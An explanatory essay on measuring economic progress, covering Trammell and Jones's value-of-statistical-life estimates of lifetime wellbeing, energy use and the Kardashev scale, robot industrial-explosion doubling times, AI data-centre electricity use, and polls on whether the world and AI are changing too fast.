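For 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones estimate that the VSL grew 6.0% a year in current dollars. They set impatience at 1%, and the interest rate averages 4.7%:

6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year

Over 84 years, growth of 2.3% a year multiplies lifetime utility by e^(0.023 × 84), or about 6.9, so an American in 2024 had about seven times as much to lose by dying as one in 1940. When Trammell and Jones adjust for inflation, the VSL's growth rate becomes 2.2% and the interest rate becomes 0.9%, but lifetime utility still grows by 2.3% a year.

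The interest rate is the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus one percentage point. Trammell and Jones add the point because investors accept a lower return on bills that they can easily sell. The added point happens to cancel the 1% for impatience, so the main estimate compares the VSL with the return on Treasury bills. In an earlier version of the calculation, Trammell found that a dollar kept in Treasury bills from 1940 would have become $19.65 by 2024. The VSL rose about 131-fold over the same period, which is about 6.7 times as much (131 / 19.65).

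| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility | Level at end of period (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 2.7 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 6.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 8.7 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% | 6.9 |

(All rates are per year. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

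For comparison, Trammell and Jones score real consumption with a fixed formula, ln(c / 1,000), where c is annual consumption in dollars. This treats life on $1,000 a year as no better than death. If someone's consumption rises from $10,000 to $60,000 a year, their score rises from ln 10 to ln 60, or from 2.3 to 4.1, an increase of less than 80%. If their consumption then rose a thousandfold, their score would not quite triple. With actual US consumption, the score in 2024 is 1.9 times its 1940 level, or 2.4 times after allowing for longer lives.

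Longer lives explain only a little of the larger rise in the VSL-based measure. According to Trammell, a 25-year-old American man could expect 42.5 more years in 1940 and 47.4 in 1980, an increase of less than 12%. If the rise is real, most of it must therefore come from each year of life getting better.

These figures come from slides dated March 2026. The abstract of the working paper that Trammell and Jones released later that year gives a more cautious estimate of the increase, "more than a factor of five". That matches a second calculation in the slides, which assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income and gives a factor of 5.1.

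City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes separate research in which two MIT economists used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for improvements in quality. They found that Americans' real consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, rather than 10.3-fold. This supports the view that living standards rose faster than official figures show, but it can't confirm a sevenfold rise in lifetime utility, which is a different quantity.

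### Did life get worse after 1980?

In the table, lifetime utility falls by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024. The most likely explanation is that the VSL figures for the two dates are not comparable.

Up to 1980, Trammell and Jones use Costa and Kahn's estimates, which apply the same method to similar workers in every census. Trammell and Jones's growth rates match the growth in the midpoints of Costa and Kahn's ranges, which rise from about $0.85 million in 1940 to $4.7 million in 1980 (in 1990 dollars). For 2024 they switch to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million, which is based on the average of nine studies of a broad cross-section of workers. Those studies used different methods and better records of deaths at work.

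Costa and Kahn projected their series forward and got a VSL of $8.5 million to $12.1 million for 2000, in 2002 dollars. That is roughly $15 million to $21 million in 2024 prices, so their projection for 2000 is higher than the Department's figure for 2024. If the VSL had followed their path, the decline would have been smaller or absent. Trammell doubts that much can be learned from extending the series to the present with official figures.

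The differences between earlier decades are not very reliable either. Costa and Kahn's estimate for 1960 has such a wide margin of error that the extra pay for one more death per million hours could have been anything from zero to nearly $5 an hour. Lifetime utility probably did not follow the table's pattern of stalling in the 1950s and then doubling in the 1960s. The rise from 1940 to 1980 is much better established, because the estimates for those two years are more precise and far apart.

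Costa and Kahn think the true rise between 1940 and 1980 was, if anything, larger than they estimated. For example, they couldn't separate pay for the risk of death from pay for the risk of injury. Injuries were more common in 1940, so this probably inflates the 1940 figure more than the 1980 one. Injured workers and their families also received better compensation by 1980, which reduced the extra pay workers needed to take dangerous jobs.

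### One percentage point changes everything

The calculation compounds over 84 years, so a small error in any of its three inputs has a large effect. An error of one percentage point a year changes the result by a factor of e^0.84, or about 2.3. If the interest rate were one point lower, Trammell and Jones's main estimate would rise from 6.9 to 16.1, and if it were one point higher, the estimate would fall to 3.0. Adding a point to the rate of impatience or to VSL growth raises the result by the same factor.

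These are their results when the VSL rises in proportion to income:

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 11.9 |
| Treasury bills + 1 point (main case) | 5.1 |
| Treasury bills + 2 points | 2.2 |
| Treasury bills + 3 points | 1.0 |
| Treasury bills + 4 points | 0.4 |

With the highest rate, Americans would have lost more than half of their lifetime utility since 1940, which is hard to believe. But the Treasury bill rate isn't obviously the right one either. The formula requires the rate at which people trade present for future spending, and different people face different rates. A family with a mortgage or credit card debt can earn a much higher return by paying it off than by buying a Treasury bill.

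Trammell tested the early part of the series by assuming a hypothetical risk-free return of about 7% a year. Even with this high return and no impatience, lifetime utility rises 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% for yearly wellbeing under the conventional method. The interest rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap before 1980, but the test doesn't rule this out for the period since then.

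Precautionary saving is a deeper problem. It can keep the interest rate low even when people think an extra dollar will probably lose value quickly. If the disaster they fear never comes, the value of a dollar falls faster than the interest rate implied, and the formula overstates the growth in wellbeing. Trammell points out that the estimate is still right on average across all the ways history could have gone, as long as savers judged the risks correctly. But the United States may have been luckier than average between 1940 and 1980.

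The size of this effect depends on how much the value of an extra dollar varies. Shares have earned far more than safe bonds, and standard theory can explain this only if that value varies greatly from year to year. Trammell and Jones report that allowing for this much variation can make their estimate of utility growth negative. They call the issue "tricky" and are still working on it.

### How fast does the VSL rise with income?

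Because there is no consistent series of VSL estimates after 1980, the estimated growth in lifetime utility depends heavily on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, Trammell and Jones find a 5.1-fold increase in lifetime utility since 1940. The increase is 21-fold with an elasticity of 1.3 but only 1.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.7, which is less than the conventional estimate.

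Estimates of the elasticity span all three of these values. Costa and Kahn found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 for 1940 to 1980. Most of the reviews they cite, which combine estimates from many studies, report elasticities between 0.4 and 1.0, but one reports a range of 1.7 to 2.3. Costa and Kahn suspect that the reviews differ because they include different studies.

Theory gives some reason to prefer the higher values. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and both changes raise the VSL. In the standard models, this makes the elasticity at least 1. Trammell would find a lower value surprising but doesn't rule it out, since those models assume the same fixed relationship between consumption and wellbeing that he rejects. When he recalculated the 1940–1980 figures with an elasticity of 0.5, the gap between the VSL-based and conventional estimates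 shrank but did not come close to disappearing.

Willingness to pay for safety is an appealing measure of well-being because people's choices can reflect new goods and freedoms that national income misses. If an economist estimates the VSL by assuming that it moves with income, the estimate contains no new information about those choices, so it loses this advantage.

### Other reasons to avoid death

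Even a perfectly measured VSL could rise without people's lives improving. For example, workers may have changed their minds about how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose coal miners once thought mining was half as deadly as it was, and so asked for half the extra pay they would have wanted had they known the true risk. If they later learned the true risk, the measured VSL would double although nobody's life had improved. Trammell finds this kind of explanation plausible because people often judge small risks badly.

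People may also have become more afraid of death. The formula measures how much better life is than death, so a person's VSL rises if they stop believing in heaven or come to feel more strongly that others need them, even if their life is no better than before. Trammell and Jones acknowledge both possibilities, and Trammell thinks such changes may be part of the explanation.

The pain of dying is a less serious problem. Suppose avoiding the pain of an early death is worth 1 point and the rest of a person's life is also worth 1 point, for a total of 2. If the total later doubles to 4 while the pain stays the same, the rest of their life is now worth 3 points, three times as much as before, so the formula would understate the improvement.

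Trammell also answers two objections. First, young men in 1940 may have expected to die in the coming war, which would have lowered their VSL and exaggerated the later rise. But lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, so the result doesn't depend on 1940. Second, the Euler equation describes one person over time, while the VSL figures compare young men in 1940 with different young men in 1980. Most people earn more as they age, so an extra dollar probably loses value faster over one person's life than from one generation of young men to the next. This again suggests that the formula understates growth in wellbeing, although young men who expect to have children might value an extra dollar more in the future.

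Trammell judges that the gap between the two methods is too large for any one of these explanations. He treats it as weak evidence for several at once, including faster growth in wellbeing, slower growth in the VSL, greater fear of death, changing beliefs about risk, and good luck. That reading seems fair. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that American lives have only doubled in value, but it isn't enough to put a firm number on the true increase.

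### How would the measure behave under advanced AI?

Trammell recommends "some improvement of" this measure for tracking how well off people become as AI advances. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, he and Jones also suggest that benefits of AI which GDP misses may appear as a higher VSL. In principle, the VSL could rise before the benefits arrive. Someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2040 has more to lose by dying in 2030, and should demand more money to do dangerous work now.

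But fast growth may also bring very high interest rates, which lower the measure unless the VSL rises as well. Suppose AI makes existing goods so abundant that the interest rate reaches 31%. With impatience at 1%, an extra dollar then loses value at 30% a year. People should want about 30% more dollars each year for the same risk, even if their lives are no better, and more than that if their lives are improving. If the VSL in the official statistics rises only 4% a year because nobody has measured it afresh, the formula gives

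4 + 1 − 31 = −26% a year

Lifetime utility would then seem to be collapsing while people were becoming better off.

The opposite can happen when AI brings new goods that people badly want to buy. Suppose these goods raise lifetime utility by 5% a year but raise the benefit of an extra dollar by 10% a year. People then become more willing to risk their lives for money, so the VSL falls about 5% a year. The interest rate would be −9%, and the formula would correctly give −5 + 1 + 9 = 5%. Trammell mentions that the VSL could fall this way. Such a fall would mislead anyone who looked at the VSL alone, and it would break the usual pattern in which people grow more cautious as they get richer.

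The formula itself fails when there is a risk of extinction. An annuity can compensate people for the risk of their own death because the survivors receive the money of those who die, but nobody survives extinction. The interest rate has to rise instead, and in the formula this rise wrongly counts as a fall in the value of an extra dollar. Suppose people learn that there is now a 2% chance of extinction every year. Their lifetime utility falls once, when they hear the news, and a well-measured VSL should reflect that. But the interest rate stays 2 percentage points higher for as long as the danger lasts, so the formula also subtracts 2% every year. After ten years, the estimate would be about 18% too low.

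An economist could correct this by adding the yearly chance of extinction back into the formula, but would have to estimate that chance from other evidence. Even a small correction would matter over a long period. When Trammell and Jones drop the assumption about annuities and add back ordinary mortality, annual growth rises by only about one percentage point, but the increase since 1940 rises from 6.9-fold to 17.3-fold.

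The statistics would probably be too slow for a rapid transition in any case. Costa and Kahn had one observation every ten years, and they stopped at 1980 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics no longer published comparable figures by industry for 1990. The U.S. Department of Transportation now publishes a VSL every year, which reached $14.2 million for 2025. But the yearly updates since 2012 reflect only changes in prices and real incomes, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). An AI product that made life much better without affecting incomes or prices would not change the official VSL.

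Updating the VSL can also distort its measured growth. The Department raised its VSL from $5.8 million for 2007 to $9.1 million for 2012, mainly because it replaced older studies with newer ones. Applying the formula to those two figures would have shown VSL growth of 9% a year, most of it due to the change in method. If robots take over the most dangerous work, or people no longer need wages, economists will lose their main source of evidence. They will have to rely more on what people pay for safer products, or on surveys about hypothetical risks, in which the amounts people say they would pay often don't rise in proportion to the size of the risk.

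Finally, the measure covers only the wellbeing of people who are alive to make these choices. It would miss harm to animals, except where people's concern for animals affects how much they value their own lives. It would also miss the wellbeing of any AI systems that turned out to have it, however many there were.

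## What does energy use reveal?

Energy use is a physical quantity, so measuring it doesn't require a price index or a theory about what people want. Statisticians add up the fuel people burn and the electricity that dams, reactors, wind turbines and solar panels generate. The joule, the unit of energy, never changes. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts (joules per second), or roughly 2,500 watts per person, about 25 times what a human body uses.

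Energy use is also not path-dependent. The two countries in the string quartet example ended up with the same food but different real GDP. They would use the same amount of energy if they grew that food in the same way.

Trammell recommends tracking energy consumption to see how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment", meaning the matter and energy that civilisation could ever reach. "Spend" suits coal and uranium better than sunlight, because the sun burns at the same rate whether or not anyone builds solar panels. For solar power, the index measures how much of the sun's energy people capture.

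### Primary energy, electricity and useful work

Primary energy is the energy in coal, oil, wind or sunlight before anyone converts it. A typical coal plant turns less than half of the energy in its coal into electricity, and the rest escapes as heat. Useful work is the energy that remains after the final conversion, such as the motion of a car. A petrol car turns about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion, while an electric car converts more than three quarters of the energy in its battery.

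A country that switches to solar panels and electric cars can use less primary energy while people drive just as far. Something like this has begun in China. Growth in energy demand there fell to 1.7% in 2025, partly because renewables replaced less efficient coal, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

The switch to solar power also creates a small index problem. Statisticians can count a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as one kilowatt-hour of primary energy, or as the two or three kilowatt-hours of coal that would have produced it. Both conventions are reasonable, but they give different totals and growth rates.

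Electricity is easier to count, but it provided only 23% of the energy that people and businesses used in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Demand for electricity grew more than twice as fast as demand for energy overall that year, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. It has also begun to grow faster than the world economy, for the first time in three decades outside a crisis, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Some of this growth comes from new activity, such as air conditioning in homes that had none. But a family that replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump uses more electricity without making the house any warmer.

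Useful work comes closest to what people want from energy, but nobody meters it, so researchers have to estimate it from the efficiency of millions of different engines, lamps and furnaces.

### Energy and output since 1800

These are rounded figures for world primary energy, including firewood. The early ones follow estimates by Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy.

| Year | World energy use (terawatt-hours) | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
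|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 5,700 | – |
| 1900 | 12,100 | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 28,600 | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 123,000 | 3.0% |
| 2024 | 180,000 | 1.6% |

World output and energy use have both risen since 1950, but output has grown roughly one to two percentage points a year faster, so each dollar of output now takes much less energy to produce. Growth in energy use has also nearly halved since 2000, a period that includes smartphones and modern AI.

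Energy is most valuable as an index for periods without usable price data. Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, compared societies over 16,000 years in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013) using "energy capture", his term for all the energy that people obtain as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day. His estimates for the most developed Western societies rise from about 4,000 at the end of the last ice age to 31,000 in the Roman Empire, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000.

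Those societies did not pass the Roman level of energy capture again until about 1700, by which time they had printing presses, telescopes and pendulum clocks. Measured by energy alone, they had made no net progress in seventeen centuries. Morris avoided that conclusion by combining energy capture with three other measures: the size of the largest city, the capacity to wage war, and information technology. The ancient figures are educated guesses, but an error of a third would hardly matter next to a rise of more than fiftyfold.

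### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by whether they commanded energy on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. For 2 × 10¹³ watts the logarithm is 13.3, so K is 0.73. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K, so the thirtyfold increase since 1800 has added only 0.15.

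| Level | Power (watts) | K | Years to reach it at 2% growth | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | – | – |
| Type I civilisation | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 314 | 9 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 457 | 13 |
| The sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 1,544 | 44 |

The third row comes from dividing 1.7 × 10¹⁷ by 2 × 10¹³, which gives 8,500. At 2% a year, growth by that factor takes ln 8,500 / ln 1.02, or about 457 years. This is only about 13 doublings, since 8,500 is slightly more than 2¹³.

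Real GDP has no comparable ceiling, but it is connected to energy use. If output grew 30% a year and energy use per dollar of output stayed the same, energy use would pass 10¹⁶ watts in about 24 years. A forecaster who expects explosive growth to last longer than that must expect either a steep fall in energy use per dollar or an economy that extends into space.

### How fast could robots push energy use up?

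In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar take yearly doubling seriously. They argue that once AI can direct robots as well as people direct their own hands, robot factories could build more robot factories without needing more human workers.

To estimate the first doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturers, which produce about a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and machinery they own. If all of that production went into more buildings and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that run day and night under very capable AI management could double it faster, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less.

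The other estimate, which they trust less, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive, so it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the factory will make robots for years. If the number of factories also has to double, the time rises to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers would reduce it to about one year.

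Later doublings would be quicker, because manufacturers get better with practice. In most of the industries that Davidson and Hadshar look at, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that are half as expensive can multiply twice as fast. Suppose it takes three doublings, as for the economy as a whole. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each:

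3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

In theory, any number of doublings could fit into six years, but Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than raw materials, to stop the process. If people generated much more energy on Earth than the planet receives from the sun, the waste heat would make it uninhabitable. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts. That would power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 so far, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double about 30 times.

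After those 30 doublings, the learning curves imply a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the aggressive case. The last figure is a good reason not to trust the curves that far out. Davidson and Hadshar set the lower limit at days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. Trammell's octopus, which doubles about every 20 days, falls between the two. They also warn that one type of machinery with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

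One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a factory powered by solar panels could not double as fast as the paper suggests. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that runs on them can't double in much less than a year, however quick its robots are. Lighter panels would recoup that energy sooner, even if they wore out within a few years. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that a fast-growing economy would use cheap, disposable infrastructure for similar reasons. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he does not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

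Other estimates of the early pace are similar. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what each American industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling after allowing for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at past surges in production, such as mobilisation for the Second World War and the growth of the drone industry since the invasion of Ukraine. A similar surge in robotics would double the number of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months and of more established types every 10 to 16 months. New factories take at least six to nine months to build even in China, and more than two years in most Western countries.

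Binder's analysis and Davidson and Hadshar's both start from American industrial data and assume that AI has already removed the need for workers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, if that assumption holds, a doubling time of around a year seems a sensible guess for the first few doublings.

Energy use could then show something that real GDP might miss. Even in Trammell's slow-growth futures, energy use would eventually soar because the robots and factories would need power. The robots themselves would add little at first. Their number would have to double more than 14 times to reach two billion, and at 100 watts each, two billion robots would add only 1% to today's energy use. Mines and factories would probably raise the total sooner, because building robots also takes energy.

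### How much energy does AI use now?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This was 17% more than the year before, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%.

The world generated 32,402 TWh that year, so data centres of all kinds used 1.5% of it. They accounted for about 7% of the year's growth in electricity use.

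The IEA's projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has risen slightly during 2026, from 950 TWh, about 3% of world electricity demand, to the 1,000 TWh reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI data centres will account for about three quarters of the growth in data centre electricity use, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

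These projections imply a rough figure for AI's present share. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If that tripling makes up three quarters of the total increase, they must have used somewhere between 175 and 195 TWh in 2025, or a little over half a percent of the world's electricity. That is an average of about 21 gigawatts, a thousandth of the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. (Counting the fuel that power stations burned to supply it might double the share.)

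News reports often give data centres' capacity instead of their electricity use, which makes them sound bigger. The IEA has used satellite images to track 93 large AI data centres, whose combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in the two years to September 2026. It would reach about 50 gigawatts if their owners finished them all. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* puts the capacity of all the world's data centres at about 120 gigawatts. Their electricity use of 485 TWh a year averages only 55 gigawatts, less than half their capacity, because data centres rarely run at full power and new ones fill up with servers gradually.

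Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects growth to slow because of shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging, power equipment and grid connections. AI's energy use over the next few years will therefore depend partly on how fast companies can build electrical transformers, and a shortage of these does not mean that the technology itself is slowing down.

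So far AI has barely affected total world energy use. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rated growth in primary energy as neutral evidence of an AI-driven transformation and growth in electricity generation as mild evidence.

### When progress means using less

Energy is an input, and much of technological progress consists of getting more out of each joule. Computing is the extreme case. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. That is roughly a trillionfold improvement, while world energy use rose about fivefold. Total energy use therefore reflects almost none of this improvement.

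AI is improving even faster. The IEA reports that better chips and software have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 and each task took a tenth as much as the year before, they could have done 15 times as many tasks. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of quality-adjusted AI output rose 24-fold in the same year. Both figures are rough, but both are far larger than a 50% increase.

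In practice people moved on to video, long chains of reasoning and agents that work on their own, rather than just asking for 15 times as many of the same answers. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. William Stanley Jevons noticed something similar in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Greater efficiency can therefore raise or lower total energy use, depending on how much more people do as a result.

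Some large technological changes would barely raise or lower energy use. The IEA estimates that if simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. That is about 0.01% of the world's electricity, even though the switch would change how billions of people look things up. A better algorithm running on existing chips might use no additional energy, even if it designed a new drug or did the work of a thousand engineers.

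The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, because most of the extra growth would be in services and in rich countries, where output depends less on energy. Known uses of AI to save energy, such as running factories more efficiently, could cut final energy consumption by about 3% if companies and households adopted them widely. These effects could nearly cancel out, so AI's impact might not be visible in total energy use. However, the IEA's estimate assumes fairly ordinary growth and doesn't cover robots that build robots.

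Rich countries had already grown for years without using more energy. The United States used slightly less primary energy in 2023 than in 2005, although its real GDP was about 40% higher. This is partly because Americans now import goods they used to make, which moved the energy use to countries such as China. But efficient lighting, better engines and a shift towards services also kept energy use down. Electricity use was also flat for about two decades, until data centres and new factories increased demand, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. A forecaster who relied on American electricity figures would have missed the arrival of smartphones, cloud computing and the first large language models.

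Energy statistics also include wasted energy. A draughty house adds more to the total than a well-insulated one kept at the same temperature, and an AI agent stuck in a loop uses as much power as one solving a problem. In 2025, US energy demand rose at its second-fastest rate this century, excluding recoveries from recessions. The IEA attributed the rise to data centres, busy factories and a cold winter.

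## How fast does the world feel as if it is changing?

The felt rate of change is how fast people feel the world is changing. It matters in itself because people and institutions have to adapt to new technology, and many can't adapt any faster than they do now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that faster research would not have shortened.

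In his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, the American writer Alvin Toffler used the title phrase for the distress people feel when too much changes in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes, and pointed out that people spent the first 650 of them in caves and that most everyday goods date from the 800th. He thought the distress came from people keeping their possessions, homes, jobs and friends for less and less time.

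Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, argues in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that technology gets faster, that jobs and ways of living go out of date sooner, and that people pack more into each day. Faster technology should give people more free time, but they use the time it saves to do more. An email takes less time to write than a letter, so people write many more emails. Rosa also thinks that social change once took several generations, then about one, and now happens several times in a lifetime. A farmer's son usually became a farmer, and an industrial worker often kept one occupation until retirement, but people today expect to change occupation more than once.

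### Does spending follow attention?

Trammell tentatively grants that real GDP growth might be a fair proxy for how fast the world feels as if it is changing, though not for prosperity. For this to be true, each good's share of spending would have to be close to its share of people's attention.

Another million free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, for example, would add nothing to real GDP growth, and they wouldn't make the world feel any different either, because hardly anyone would notice. If each good's growth matters in proportion to the attention people give it, then

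felt rate of change = Σ aᵢ gᵢ

This is the formula for real GDP growth with each good's spending share, sᵢ, replaced by its share of attention, aᵢ.

Path-dependence is a flaw in a measure of prosperity, but a measure of how fast the world feels as if it is changing should depend on the path. A country that gains string quartets and later loses them has had a more eventful history than one that never had them, even if both end up with the same goods. Trammell notes that a less direct path can make the change feel either more or less wild.

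Real GDP growth can still understate felt change, because losses cancel gains. Suppose two goods each get half of spending and half of attention, and one grows 10% while the other shrinks 10%. Real GDP growth is zero, although the quantities of both goods have changed. An index of felt change would probably have to average the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, which would give 10%.

### Money and time

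The assumption that spending follows attention can fail badly for a single good. Suppose a service takes up 25% of people's waking time but only 1% of their spending, and its output doubles in a year while everything else stays the same:

- Weighted by spending, it adds 0.01 × 100% = 1 percentage point to growth.
- Weighted by time, it adds 0.25 × 100% = 25 points, which is close to the threshold for explosive growth.

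An activity's actual shares of time and spending can differ almost as much. According to the American Time Use Survey, people aged 15 and over sleep about nine hours a day and watch television for a little over two and a half hours, or about 17% of their waking time. Televisions, subscriptions and similar items account for only 1% to 2% of household spending. Health care, by contrast, accounts for about 18% of US GDP, but the average person spends only minutes a day on it.

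Paid work takes about three and a half hours a day, averaged over everyone and including weekends. That is nearly a quarter of waking time, yet it has no spending share of its own, because people sell their work instead of buying it. If AI changed how everyone did their job but not what they produced, none of that change would show up in real GDP growth.

These mismatches would matter less if they cancelled out. The difference between the two growth rates is

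Σ (aᵢ − sᵢ) gᵢ

This is small if the goods that take more attention than money grow about as fast as the goods that take more money than attention. But free and cheap digital services take a lot of attention and also grow unusually fast, so real GDP growth probably understates the felt rate of change. (This is separate from their consumer surplus. Someone can spend hours a day on an app that they would give up for a few dollars.)

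Time is also an imperfect measure of attention. A television may be on in the background, and a cancer diagnosis that takes an hour can dominate someone's thoughts for a year. Some of the changes people notice most, such as wars, are not goods.

### Asking people directly

Ipsos, a polling company, asks people whether they agree that the world today is changing too fast. In early 2024, 85% of people across 50 markets and 75% of Americans agreed, according to Ipsos' *Reacting to Change*. By October 2026, the American figure was 83%, the highest since Ipsos introduced the question in 2024, according to its *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026).

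That is weak evidence of an acceleration. The 75% and the 83% come from different surveys, and Ipsos' *Global Affairs* (2026) calls the rise over the past year slight. The same poll found that 65% of Americans had recently felt stressed, also a record. The United States was at war with Iran and consumer confidence was at its lowest since 2011, so people had reasons other than technology to feel unsettled.

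People also seem to say the world is changing too quickly whatever is happening. Most of the 16,000 people in an early Ipsos survey of 20 countries agreed that it was, according to TelecomTV's *Stop the world! Almost half of us want to get off*. Ipsos' *In Search of a New Consensus* (2024) lists the feeling among the constants of public opinion. Since 83% of Americans already agree, the figure could rise by at most 17 points even if technology began to advance ten times faster.

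Technological change can speed up without people noticing, because they get used to it. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues studied more than two billion Twitter posts to see when people remarked on the weather. People stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, because their idea of normal weather came mostly from the previous two to eight years. If people get used to new technology in the same way, a steady stream of inventions that would have astonished them in 2020 might feel ordinary by 2030.

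Memory can cause the opposite error. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining. But when pollsters asked people about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. People also have opinions about times they never saw. Ipsos (2025) found that 44% of people in 30 countries would rather have been born in 1975 and only 24% in 2025, although 72% of them were born after 1975.

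### Too fast for whom?

Someone who answers "too fast" is comparing the speed they perceive with the speed they would like. The answer can therefore change because the world speeds up or because people become less happy with where it is going. Some surveys explicitly combine speed with approval. *Over half in S'pore say society, technology changing too fast* (Lau, 2024) reports that more than half of Singaporeans thought society and technology were changing too quickly and in ways that did not benefit them.

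Polls about AI have the same problem. In October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share in February, and a YouGov poll (2026) found a somewhat higher share in May. A July 2023 poll in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) instead asked voters whether they would prefer to slow AI down or speed it up.

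| Poll | Too fast, or slow it down | About right | Too slow, or speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Axios | 72% | – | 8% |
| February 2026, Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| May 2026, YouGov | 71% | – | 2% |
| October 2026, AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times | 64% | 27% | 8% |

AI improved greatly between the first poll and the last, but the share of respondents who wanted it to go slower hardly changed. The polls used different wording, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, anyone who used these figures to measure the pace of AI progress would conclude that it had stayed about the same throughout. Ipsos' yearly survey of attitudes to AI in 32 countries follows a similar pattern. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), attitudes shifted suddenly when ChatGPT appeared and have moved little since 2023.

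Answers also differ by party. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Both groups live with the same technology, so much of the gap probably comes from how fast they want it to develop. The gap also varies between polls, and was only five points (71% and 66%) in another YouGov poll a few months earlier. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but in the YouGov poll people under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right.

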